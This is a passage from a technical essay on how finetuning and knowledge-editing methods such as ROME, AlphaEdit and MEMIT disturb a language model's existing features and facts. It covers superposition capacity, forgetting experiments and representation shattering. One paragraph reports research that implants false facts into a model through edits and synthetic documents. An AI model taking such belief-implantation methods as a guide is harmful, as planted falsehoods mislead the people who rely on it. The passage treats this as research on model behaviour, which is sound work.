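The old circuit might adjust to the label's new position, since that would reduce its errors. Bushnaq replied that, if so, the fear circuit in the model without labels should also adjust, and could start to read "high-scoring". In both models, this depends on whether training on the finetuning data pushes the old circuit to change. Data about Scrabble does little to push the fear circuit to change in either model.

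On rereading Newgas's comment, Bushnaq noticed that the two cases might differ. In the model without labels, the old and new directions differ by a meaningful feature, "high-scoring", whereas the difference when a label moves is mostly "unstructured". Bushnaq didn't see why this should matter, as long as the tool was precise enough to detect how far apart the directions were.

It does matter for predicting what the circuits will do. If two read directions differ by s, they respond differently to high-scoring and low-scoring animals, as in the rhino example. We couldn't predict which inputs this would happen for from the angle between the directions alone. But moving a label can create a meaningful difference too. In the example above, the label moves directly away from the new feature, so the old circuit picks up more interference from that feature than the new one does. In both kinds of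 model, a tool would need to identify the difference, not just measure its size.

Bushnaq's variant with fifty extra random dimensions was also a reply to Newgas. If the elephant circuits read the whole elephant direction, removing the attributes leaves the same random part in the old and new circuits, so the model passes Newgas's test. But the features still don't form a dictionary, so a residual notion of an elephant doesn't solve the original problem. For Bushnaq, the important point was that the features' geometry is meaningful and that circuits use it.

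### How much of the argument survives

Bushnaq's example of a moving label shows that finetuning can leave old and new circuits misaligned in any model, but it doesn't show that models with and without labels are alike. When the label moves by 10°, the residuals of the old and new circuits still point in nearly the same direction, whereas a model without labels has no residual. Newgas was therefore right that a label gives circuits from different stages of training something to share, however many attributes the model adds or changes.

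A model without labels probably still has some notion of an elephant. After finetuning, the old combination of attributes still picks out elephants, old circuits still use it, and new circuits may read it as part of a longer combination. But the model has no way to keep the elephant's identity separate from its attributes. That would matter for an elephant with many unusual attributes, or after many rounds of finetuning, but one new fact changes little.

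The argument also depends on how the model stores the new fact, and Newgas described only one of the possible ways. In the discussion of the thousand animals, a commenter asked about an invented animal with a bright purple spleen, in a model with no attribute for spleen colour, and suggested that a feedforward layer could produce "purple" only when the animal and "spleen" were both present. In the same way, a finetuned model could produce "high-scoring" when the text mentions both an elephant and Scrabble. The elephant's activation would then be the same as before, and the new circuit could recognise elephants by exactly the same direction as the fear circuit.

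Something similar holds even if the model adds a new feature to the elephant's activation. For a fact that the model can't work out from the spelling, such as which company uses an elephant as its logo, some circuit has to recognise the elephant before it can write the new feature. Because the feature isn't there yet, that circuit has to use what the model already had, which in a model without labels means the old attributes. Only circuits that act after the feature is written can read the longer combination that Newgas described.

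## How does a new feature fit into an activation space already in use?

In the worked example, "high-scoring" was easy to add because its direction was perpendicular to everything the fear circuit read. Newgas also allowed for the old features rotating slightly. In a crowded activation space, the new direction will overlap with old ones, and training can move the old features more than slightly. The overlap and the movement can differ greatly in size.

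### The size of the interference

Suppose an old circuit reads the activation a along a direction r of length 1. Finetuning adds a feature with strength c along a direction f, also of length 1. The circuit's reading becomes

r · (a + c f) = r · a + c (r · f).

When the new feature is active, the reading stays the same only if f is perpendicular to r. A direction perpendicular to every old read direction exists only if those directions don't span the whole space. A feedforward layer usually has more neurons than its input has dimensions, so its read directions alone can span the space. If they do, some old circuit will pick up the new feature, whatever direction f has.

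If f is random, its typical overlap with r is about 1/√d in d dimensions, by the same estimate as in the thousand-animals model. That is 0.14 in that model's fifty dimensions, but only 0.016 in 4,096.

A threshold easily removes an error of 0.016. If k new features are active at once and their overlaps have random signs, the typical error is √(k/d), where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the error reaches 0.5 only when about a thousand new features are active.

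The squared error from one feature is about 1/d, so doubling the width of a layer halves it. Similarly, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the loss of toy models with a lot of superposition falls roughly in inverse proportion to width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) points to experiments on language models that support the same relationship.

### Allocated capacity

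Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured crowding by the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. If φᵢ is the vector along which the model writes feature i, its allocated capacity is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / [(φᵢ · φ₁)² + (φᵢ · φ₂)² + …],

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. A feature of length 1 with a single neighbour at a cosine of 0.1 has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. If finetuning adds another feature of length 1 at a cosine of 0.3, the capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.01 + 0.09), or 0.91.

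If features vary independently and by equal amounts, a feature's capacity is also the squared correlation between its true value and its reading. In this example, the share of the reading's variation that comes from the feature itself falls from 99% to 91%.

The capacities of the features in a layer can't add up to more than the layer's number of dimensions. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions holds 40,960 features in random directions. Each has a capacity of about 0.091, for a total of about 3,724. If one more random feature is added, it also gets about 0.091. Most of that comes from the old features, which together lose about 0.083, or only about two millionths each.

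Trained toy models seem to have even less spare capacity. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 small networks to compress 1,024 features into between 16 and 512 dimensions. The features' capacities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. In a layer that full, any capacity a new feature gains must come from the others. The researchers tested only toy models.

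Which features get less space depends on the training objective. In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, the best allocation tends to give a dimension each to the most important features, meaning those that help most to reduce the loss. Less important features share dimensions, and the least important are left out. But during finetuning the loss covers only the new data, so nothing rewards the model for keeping a feature that matters only for old facts.

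### How training moves the old features

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as the result of feature vectors rotating and changing length. When a feature rotates towards another, the two overlap more and both lose capacity. When a feature shrinks, which the paper calls fading, it loses capacity to any feature it already overlaps with. For example, if a feature and its only neighbour both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.3, halving the feature's length lowers its capacity from 0.92 to 0.74. Later layers can't restore lost capacity.

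A circuit can also give the wrong output when the features it reads have kept all their capacity. The fear circuit in the model without labels adds up "grey", "big" and "mammal" and fires when the sum is above 2. If finetuning shrinks all three to 60% of their length, the sum for an elephant drops from 3 to 1.8 and the circuit stops firing, even though the attributes are still perpendicular. A lower threshold would fix this, but training on Scrabble scores is unlikely to lower it.

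To work out when such changes happen, Masip and colleagues analysed what they call a feature-reader model. Each feature i has a strength fᵢ on a given input and a vector φᵢ that training adjusts directly. The activation is the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by its strength, and the prediction is the dot product of this sum with a reader w. The model learns task A, then task B with a new reader. With squared error as the loss, a training step on task B changes each feature vector on average by

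change in φᵢ = −η × [average of (prediction − target) × fᵢ] × w,

where η is the step size. The paper writes the bracket as

γ₁Sᵢ₁ + γ₂Sᵢ₂ + … − βᵢ.

Here γⱼ = w · φⱼ is how strongly the reader responds to feature j, Sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, and βᵢ is the average of the target times fᵢ. A feature's vector moves only along the new reader's direction, and only if the feature tends to be active when the prediction is wrong. The reader also moves, along the vectors of the active features.

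An example with one feature shows what this does to an old circuit. The feature is always active at strength 1, and its vector starts at (1, 0). An old circuit reads along (1, 0), so it gets 1. The new reader starts at (0.6, 0.8), so it initially predicts 0.6. The table shows the result of gradient descent with very small steps for three targets.

| Target in the new task | Final feature vector | Length | Rotation | Old circuit's reading |
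|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.12, 0.14) | 1.13 | 7° | 1.12 |
| 0 | (0.85, −0.28) | 0.89 | 18° | 0.85 |
| −1 | (0.81, −0.79) | 1.13 | 44° | 0.81 |

With a target of 1, the feature grows and the old circuit reads it too strongly. With a target of 0, the new task doesn't use the feature, so it shrinks and rotates away from the new reader. A target of −1 rotates the feature furthest, although it ends up longer than it began. In all three cases, a realigned circuit could still recover the feature perfectly, because there is no other feature for it to overlap with.

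Old knowledge is best preserved when the new task activates none of the old features. Their strengths are then zero, so the average in the formula is zero and the features don't move. The exception is when training uses weight decay, a common setting that weakens even these unused features by shrinking all weights slightly at every step.

The worst case in the analysis is a new task that activates the old features but gives them a conflicting role. The pressure is strongest on features that often occur with others the new reader responds to. Masip and colleagues also point to features that are active but uninformative for the new task, since nothing in training then favors preserving their capacity.

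Adding readers makes things worse because a feature can move along each of their directions. With p readers in m dimensions, the part of the space that none of them reads may shrink to m − p dimensions. Depth adds a different problem, because a feature's vector in a late layer depends on the weights of all earlier layers. If three layers in a row each keep 90% of a feature's strength, 73% is left. The researchers conjectured that fading is more likely than rotation in deep networks, since any one layer can shrink a feature, while keeping its direction requires all the layers to stay coordinated.

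### Testing the analysis

Masip and colleagues trained the feature-reader model on five tasks in sequence, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five readers per task. Each feature was absent 90% of the time. They scored forgetting from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They also measured it by fitting linear probes to the changed activations and testing how much the probes could still recover.

Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks used separate features. When they shared all their features, forgetting was 0.21 if the features' roles were identical, 0.33 if they were opposite, and 0.36 if the old features were active but uninformative.

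Much of this came from the old readers misreading features that were still intact. With identical roles, the probes showed almost no forgetting, but the feature vectors had grown by about 44%, so the old readers responded too strongly to them. With opposite roles, the vectors grew by the same amount, but the probes still showed forgetting of 0.16. The researchers attribute that loss to a rearrangement of the features that stopped their overlaps from cancelling out.

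The predictions about readers and depth also held. When tasks shared features, more readers caused more forgetting, and deeper versions of the model lost far more capacity. The deeper versions showed some forgetting even when tasks used separate features, apparently because feature vectors grew and old readers decoded them incorrectly. The protection in the best case therefore comes partly from using the simplest model, in which each feature has its own vector that nothing else can change.

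As a case study, the researchers trained a small vision transformer, with six layers and 128 dimensions, on ten kinds of images in five stages. Each stage was a separate task with two kinds of images and its own output classifier. To follow features across the stages, they used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder learns one list of features for several models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. The researchers tracked the five most important features of each task.

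As accuracy on earlier tasks fell, the features in the layer before the output faded, while the overlap between them barely changed. To test whether accuracy fell because the features were being misread, the researchers built new classifiers from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but recovered little on the others. The researchers trained without weight decay, so it can't explain the fading.

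Features gained capacity in earlier layers. When all ten classes shared one classifier, overlap seemed to matter more, so the kind of damage depends on the setup. Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model was small and the crosscoder only approximates the features the model uses.

### Why strong features survive

Overlap alone doesn't determine which features disappear. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and trained a network on a series of tasks, each with its own set of features. The layer they studied had fewer dimensions than each task had features. At each point in training, they activated one feature at a time and measured its strength R (the length of its vector) and its overlap S (the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto its direction).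 They then fitted an equation for how fast R changed.

Weak features that overlapped heavily with others lost strength fastest. Strong features stayed stable or grew slightly, despite a lot of overlap. Features were most fragile soon after they first appeared in training. Overlap dropped briefly at the start of each new task and then rose again.

In these terms, the formula for allocated capacity becomes

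C = R² / (R² + S).

With an overlap of 1, a feature of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8, while one of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2. Weak, overlapped features therefore start with the least capacity, and the experiment suggests that they also lose the most.

Old features may fare worse in ordinary finetuning than they did here, because this network kept training on stored examples from earlier tasks, which many finetuning runs don't do. The researchers also measured feature strength rather than accuracy, and in the experiments by Masip and colleagues, old readers misread features because those features had become stronger. The fitted equations varied between runs, but the pattern for weak and strong features was stable.

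### When overlap is useful

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for overlap, although all of these measures treat it as harmful. In incidental interference, unrelated topics such as marine biology and abstract algebra may share directions to save space, because they almost never appear together. Structural interference occurs between concepts whose relationship the model must represent, such as the days of the week.

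Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, 120° apart, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The capacities are 2/3 for each hand sign and 1/2 for each side of the coin, which add up to 3, so the space is full, but the hand signs don't interfere with the coin. Some versions of the game have a fourth sign, "well". If the model spaces the four signs evenly in the same plane, each has a capacity of 1/2. The new sign's capacity comes entirely from the three old signs, which drop from 2/3 to 1/2 each, and the coin is unaffected.

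A new fact may not need its own direction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to say how one American city lies relative to another, such as north-west of it. The network represented each city mainly by its two coordinates, which lay along two directions. Test accuracy was 98%, and it fell only to 93% when the researchers removed everything except those two directions. A new city would be another point in the same space. Scrabble scores are also numbers, so one direction could hold the scores of all thousand animals.

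Overlap can even help a network recover a feature. Prieto and colleagues also trained small networks to compress lists of the words in a passage, using a vocabulary of 10,000 common words. "December" overlapped with "Christmas", which helped the network recover "Christmas" when both were present. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network recovered the word better when the surrounding words were included than when it was given "Beatles" alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", a threshold suppressed most false alarms.

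Allocated capacity doesn't reflect this benefit because it is calculated as if features varied independently. Two features with a cosine of 0.3 have a capacity of 0.92 each. But if they always occur together at equal strength, each reading is 1.3 times the true value and so correlates perfectly with it. The overlap causes a problem when one feature appears alone.

Overlap between related concepts in language models could make the side effects of a change easier to predict. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers mostly attribute such side effects to random superposition, and suggests that they may instead follow real relations in meaning. If so, a new feature for elephants would disturb circuits for related animals more than the 1/√d estimate implies.

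### What this means for the Scrabble fact

The best case can't happen for Scrabble scores, because finetuning on them activates the same animal features that existing circuits read. Sparsity doesn't help much either. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a thousand coincide on only one in a million, but "high-scoring" is active whenever "elephant" is, so the fear circuit gets the interference every time it processes an elephant.

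The interference should still be small. The fear circuit's read direction, g + b + m, has length √3. Adding a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would change the circuit's reading for an elephant from 3 to about 3.03 or 2.97. The reading would fall to the threshold of 2 only if the new direction had a cosine of −0.58 with the read direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The greater risk is that the old features move. Greyness and size are almost unrelated to how a word is spelled, so in finetuning data about many animals they are active but uninformative. That condition caused the most forgetting in the toy experiments. An elephant label would be less prone to forgetting if it consistently predicted the elephant's score. It might then grow, as features with a stable role did, and old circuits would read it too strongly rather than miss it.

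Finetuning on elephants alone creates a different problem. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, argue that narrow data can merge features that always occur together, because distinguishing them doesn't help on that data. Suppose "elephant" and "high-scoring" start out perpendicular and merge into one direction halfway between them. A zebra, worth 16 points, activates "high-scoring" without "elephant". After the merger, its activation reads 0.5 along both original directions, so it gives the circuits for elephant facts half the input an elephant would. Chen and colleagues derive this from a loss used in toy models, and a short finetuning run may not rearrange a language model's features this much.

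Measurements of language models are consistent with finetuning making small but selective changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after finetuning had a cosine above 0.96 in every task and layer tested, yet finetuning consistently disrupted features unrelated to the task. A cosine of 0.96 allows a perpendicular component 28% as long as the activation. A change of that size would hardly affect any one circuit if it were spread over thousands of dimensions, but it could switch off the fear circuit if much of it lay along that circuit's read direction.

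## Can a weight change be computed that leaves old facts alone?

Ordinary finetuning can damage old facts because its loss measures error only on the new data. Knowledge editing instead identifies the directions the old facts use and calculates a weight change that avoids them. It usually changes one matrix or a few, and the calculation for a single matrix is short.

### Storing one new pair

Geva, Schuster and colleagues described a key-value memory in which each neuron has its own key. The calculation uses a variant that treats the joint activity of all the neurons in a feedforward layer as one key, k, which represents a subject. The layer's second weight matrix, W, turns the key into a value, Wk. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", this value helps the model answer "Paris".

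To store a new value v\* under the key k\*, we need to add the correction r = v\* − Wk\* to what the matrix writes for that key. A rank-one change, like a LoRA update of rank 1, reads along one direction u and writes along r:

Δ = r uᵀ, so that Δk = (u · k) r for any key k.

The weight change stores the new fact in full if u · k\* = 1, and it leaves an old fact with key k unchanged only if u · k = 0.

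Suppose keys have two dimensions and the output is a single number, where 0 means Paris and 1 means Rome. The Louvre has the key (1, 0), the Eiffel Tower (0.6, 0.8) and Notre-Dame (0, 1), and all three outputs start at 0. We want to change only the Eiffel Tower's output from 0 to 1, so r = 1.

| Read direction u | Eiffel Tower | Louvre | Notre-Dame |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
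| (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The smallest weight change that stores the fact reads along the new key, but it also moves the output for the Louvre 0.6 of the way to Rome. Reading along (0, 1.25) instead stores the fact just as fully and leaves the Louvre's output unchanged, but it changes Notre-Dame's output more. In two dimensions, no direction can read the Eiffel Tower and leave the outputs for both old landmarks unchanged.

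Protecting an old key also requires a larger weight change. If the old and new keys have length 1 and a cosine of c, the shortest u that protects the old key has length 1/√(1 − c²). That is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6, but about 7 for a cosine of 0.99. Protecting a very similar subject can therefore greatly increase the disturbance to any unprotected key that overlaps with u.

### ROME

Meng and colleagues designed ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, to keep the total disturbance small. Let C be the sum of k kᵀ over a large sample of old keys. The squared changes to the old outputs then add up to |r|² uᵀCu. To minimise this while keeping u · k\* = 1, Cu has to be a multiple of k\*, which gives

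u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*).

If the sample contains the Louvre's key a hundred times and Notre-Dame's once, u is about (0.009, 1.243). The Louvre's output then changes by less than 1% of the correction, and Notre-Dame's by 124%. ROME thus protects the directions that old keys use often by putting more of the change in those they use rarely. If old keys used all directions equally, u would be the new key again, and the Louvre's output would change by 60% of the correction.

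Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. Because a subject's key depends on the words before it, they averaged the key over 50 short, randomly generated openings. They used gradient descent to find v\*, an output that would make the model complete the prompt with the new answer. They also added a penalty to discourage changes to how the model continued phrases like "The Eiffel Tower is a".

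"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME by writing false statements from the CounterFact dataset into GPT-2 XL one at a time. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% for rephrased prompts. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the share of cases in which the true answer was more probable fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%.

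### Projecting the change away from old keys

ROME keeps the disturbance small on average, whereas null-space methods aim to reduce it to zero. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, took 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to represent what the model already knows and collected their keys in a matrix K₀. They then computed a projection P that removes every direction those keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. Replacing a change Δ with ΔP gives

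(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

If the Louvre is the only old key, P sets the first coordinate to zero, and the read direction is again (0, 1.25). Some forms of LoRA training similarly keep each new update perpendicular to earlier ones.

If PK₀ is exactly zero, the edited matrix gives the same output as before for every sampled key and any weighted sum of sampled keys, but this is not guaranteed for other keys. The model can also still answer differently about a protected subject. After a ROME edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome, GPT completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". This can happen even if Obama's key and value are unchanged, because later attention layers can copy information from the Louvre's token.

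In real models, PK₀ isn't exactly zero either. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the old keys usually span the entire space, so no nonzero weight change can avoid them all. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the old keys use very little as unused. Fang and colleagues set the cutoff at an eigenvalue of 0.01 for K₀K₀ᵀ. As a result, each edit slightly changes the old outputs. When Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, these changes accumulated and often exceeded those from MEMIT, a successor to ROME without the projection P.

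The cutoff leaves almost every direction open to editing. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen directions in a layer of Llama 3 8B exceeded it, so P hardly changed anything. Editing worked about equally well without the projection. The strength of a separate penalty on the size of the weight change mattered much more, and performance collapsed when that penalty was weak. One likely reason is that giving different answers to subjects with very similar keys requires large weights, as in the example with a cosine of 0.99.

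Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter cutoff. It preserved neighbouring facts better, but the model learned the new facts less often, apparently because the removed directions also carried information needed for the edits. Their own method allows changes in every direction but penalises changes to each weight according to how much the model's predictions depend on it. On CounterFact it did slightly better than AlphaEdit, with an average score of 88.8 against 87.7 on Llama 3 8B.

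### How well the edits hold up

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and then continued to 10,000 edits. These are their results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, as percentages of prompts on which the model preferred the intended answer:

| Edits | New fact | New fact, rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
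| 2,000 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

The 2,000 edits worked, but scores on neighbouring facts fell by about 20 percentage points. On another benchmark, ZsRE, scores for unedited facts didn't fall. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the edits leave old facts alone, because the unedited facts in ZsRE are mostly about unrelated subjects, and Meng and colleagues had already warned that the benchmark is insensitive to damage to neighbouring facts.

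After 5,000 edits, all three scores were about 50%, as expected from guessing between two answers. They had partly recovered by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain. GPT-J's score on the new facts recovered almost completely, from 48% to 98%, and Suresh and Hariharan left open whether this was real or an artefact of the evaluation. They also found that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, the likely cause is a normalisation step that rescales the feedforward output before it reaches the residual stream, which changes the size of the calculated correction.

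Protection also runs out in other tests, though after different numbers of edits. Liu and colleagues made edits one at a time instead of in batches of 100 and counted only cases where the new answer was the model's top prediction. AlphaEdit scored zero on Llama 3 8B after 5,000 CounterFact edits. Their method, BetaEdit, penalises the leftover disturbance and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it also protects facts added during editing. It still scored 73% after 10,000 edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the projection during editing, because AlphaEdit's fixed projection leaves more and more edited facts unprotected.

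An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the idea that overlapping keys cause much of the trouble. They moved the edits from the subject's last token to the prompt's last token, which is often a common word like "is", so the keys of different facts became much more alike. After only 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 55%, compared with 97% for edits at the subject's last token.

### The Eiffel Tower is in Rome

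An edit that leaves every old fact unchanged can still be a bad edit, because some old answers should change. Suppose that (1, 0) is the key for "la tour Eiffel" instead of the Louvre. The edit that reads along (0.6, 0.8) moves the French name 0.6 of the way to Rome, which is now desirable, while the edit that reads along (0, 1.25) leaves it in Paris. The calculation is the same as it was for the Louvre, and the keys don't show which old answers should change with the new fact. If the sample of old facts includes a consequence of the fact being replaced, a null-space method preserves the outdated answer.

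The best-known example is a ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model can write that the tower stands across from St Peter's Basilica, so the edit affects more than the sentence used to make it. But when a prompt starts from Rome and doesn't name the tower, the model still describes the Colosseum, and when a prompt starts from Paris, it still places the Eiffel Tower there.

This is because the edit adds the correction only when the neurons fire in a pattern that overlaps with u, as they do for the words "Eiffel Tower". "Rome" and "Paris" have their own keys. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. On their project page, though, they distinguished knowing a fact from saying it, because knowledge carries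 over to other contexts. The Eiffel Tower edit meets that standard only for prompts that name the tower.

An edit can also fail when the prompt describes the subject without naming it. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films. In another test on GPT-2, an edit to where cheese comes from didn't change the answer for "fromage", but changed the answers for some individual cheeses. The edit spread to subjects with similar keys, whether or not the new fact implied anything about them. It's therefore hard to say that such an edit changes the concept of cheese rather than a region of key space around the word.

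*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically. The models wrote full answers, and another model graded them for meaning. The questions about consequences covered other names for a subject, causal implications and reversed relations. The table gives scores out of 100 for single edits to a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters.

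| Method | New fact | Rephrased | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Retrieval | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 | 41.9 |

AlphaEdit preserved unrelated facts much better than ROME but got half as many consequences right. The two-dimensional example predicts this trade-off, although the methods also differ in other ways. The retrieval method leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact into the prompt when it's relevant. The model could then work out many of the consequences, so a lack of reasoning ability doesn't fully explain the poor results of the edits.

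Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found a similar gap in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried to implant false facts, such as "cakes bake at 450°F", then gave the model related tasks, like writing code for a smart oven. Facts added with AlphaEdit rarely carried over to such tasks. Facts added by finetuning on tens of thousands of synthetic documents often carried over, unless they contradicted basic knowledge.

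How a model represents relations may also affect whether an edit can spread correctly. If a model stored "capital of" as a matrix linking the vectors of countries and cities, its transpose would give the reverse relation, and a change to one could carry over to the other. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) argues for such structures but does not settle whether large language models have them.

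### Representation shattering

The calculations so far treat old facts as separate keys, but their representations often form a larger structure. For example, a model can arrange the months in a ring. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2025) examines what happens when an edit contradicts such a structure.

One experiment used 2,048 invented entities, arranged in three unrelated circular orders. Each order had eight relations, which gave the neighbour one to four steps away in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on sequences of these facts recalled between 94% and 99% of them. It could also infer relations left out of training, such as the anticlockwise neighbour from the clockwise one. The model's internal representations of the entities formed a ring.

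To measure damage, the researchers recorded the distances between all pairs of entities in a matrix D and compared it before and after an edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖,

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every distance grows by 10%, R is 0.1. Rotating the whole ring leaves R at zero, even though a circuit with a fixed read direction might no longer read it correctly, so R can miss some kinds of damage.

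The researchers used ROME to replace correct neighbours with wrong ones up to four steps from the right answer. The table shows what happened to one of the other circular orders, which ROME was supposed to preserve.

| Steps between old and new answer | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion R, relative to one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 11.6 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 14.1 |
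| 4 | −75.4 | 15.2 |

A single edit could therefore destroy most of the model's recall, even of facts the method was meant to protect. Nishi and colleagues report that distortion also grew with distance for the other editing methods they tested, including AlphaEdit. Correcting the model's factual errors also lowered recall, by about 22 points on average. Across those corrections, R explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

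The key-value formula explains part of this. An edit shifts the output for every overlapping key k by (u · k) r, and the correction r is longer when the new answer is further from the old one. But on a ring of 2,048 entities, a new answer four steps away is only about four times as far as one a single step away, yet it caused 15 times as much distortion, with most of the increase between one step and two. So the damage must depend on more than the length of the correction.

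Nishi and colleagues then edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B with MEMIT. They made 36 edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", moving each answer one, two or three months earlier. The larger the shift, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden drop in the small model. Making 36 edits that all contradict the calendar is also a much harsher test than adding a Scrabble score that doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned.

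Ren and colleagues proposed another reason why small edits can do widespread damage. Activations vary far more along some directions than others. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions was about 75 million. A change too small to matter along a strong direction can overwhelm the normal signal along a weak one, although this does harm only if later circuits use that direction. For ROME and MEMIT, edits were retained less well when the relative changes were larger (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96). AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship.

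Later work has mostly built on the shattering result. *ManiEdit* (2026) treats the representations as a curved surface and tries to move only the small patch that a new fact concerns. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports a milder effect of editing. It projected activations for a set of prompts into two dimensions and found that the edited models' activations largely overlapped with the originals, while the finetuned models' activations formed separate clusters. This result is compatible with shattering, because a cloud of points can stay in the same place while the points inside it change their order. The comparison also suggests that ordinary finetuning moves a model's representations further than editing does.

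## What happens to old facts when training writes in new ones?

Finetuning can move a model's representations a lot without destroying the old facts. If the activations for all the old facts move together, the model may stop giving the right answers even though the differences between the facts remain. Changes that move each old fact's activations in a different direction are smaller at first, but they do lasting damage.

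### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on biographies of 4,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and all the biographies used the same sentence templates. The researchers randomly split each attribute's possible answers into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A got all their answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B got theirs from the other.

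Once the model recalled every fact, the researchers finetuned it on 500 new people without showing it any of the old ones. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly. When they came only from group B's half, group B lost little at first, but recall of group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. Recall of group A then partly recovered without further training on that group, and later declined slowly.

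Much of the knowledge must have survived the collapse, since nothing in the new data could have restored it. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer above all others in group A's half for 86% of the group's facts. Suppose Boston and Denver are in group A's half and Lisbon is in group B's. For a person in group A who comes from Boston, the model gives Boston a score of 5, Denver 1 and Lisbon 0. If finetuning adds 6 to the score of every city in group B's half, the model answers "Lisbon", but it still scores Boston above Denver. Subtracting the 6 restores the right answer.

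### Why the old facts move together

To explain these stages, Palit and colleagues studied a much simpler network with only two weight matrices. Each fact has a key,

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction that all facts share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the transformer, the keys for facts about birthplaces overlap because the sentences have similar wording. The matrix W₁ turns a key into a hidden state, h = W₁k. A normalisation step rescales h to a fixed length, and the matrix W₂ converts the result into a score for each possible answer.

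For each new fact j, let δⱼ be the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. Moving the hidden state against δⱼ makes the correct answer more likely. With n new facts and a small step size η, gradient descent changes W₁ by

ΔW₁ = −(η/n) (δ₁k₁ᵀ + δ₂k₂ᵀ + …).

An old fact with key k isn't in the training data, but its hidden state is W₁k, so it changes too:

Δh = −(η/n) [(k₁ · k) δ₁ + (k₂ · k) δ₂ + …].

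In a space with many dimensions, the specific parts of different keys are nearly perpendicular, so every overlap kⱼ · k is close to α. Replacing each overlap with α gives

Δh ≈ −ηα × (average of the δⱼ).

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move by the same vector, called the common shift.

The shift hides group A because every new fact's gradient includes a push towards the same half of the answers. At the start of finetuning, the model spreads its predictions for unfamiliar people over both halves, but all the correct answers lie in one. The correct answer within that half varies from person to person, so the other parts of the gradients mostly cancel out. When the researchers drew the new answers from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together almost as far, but the push towards either half was ten times weaker.

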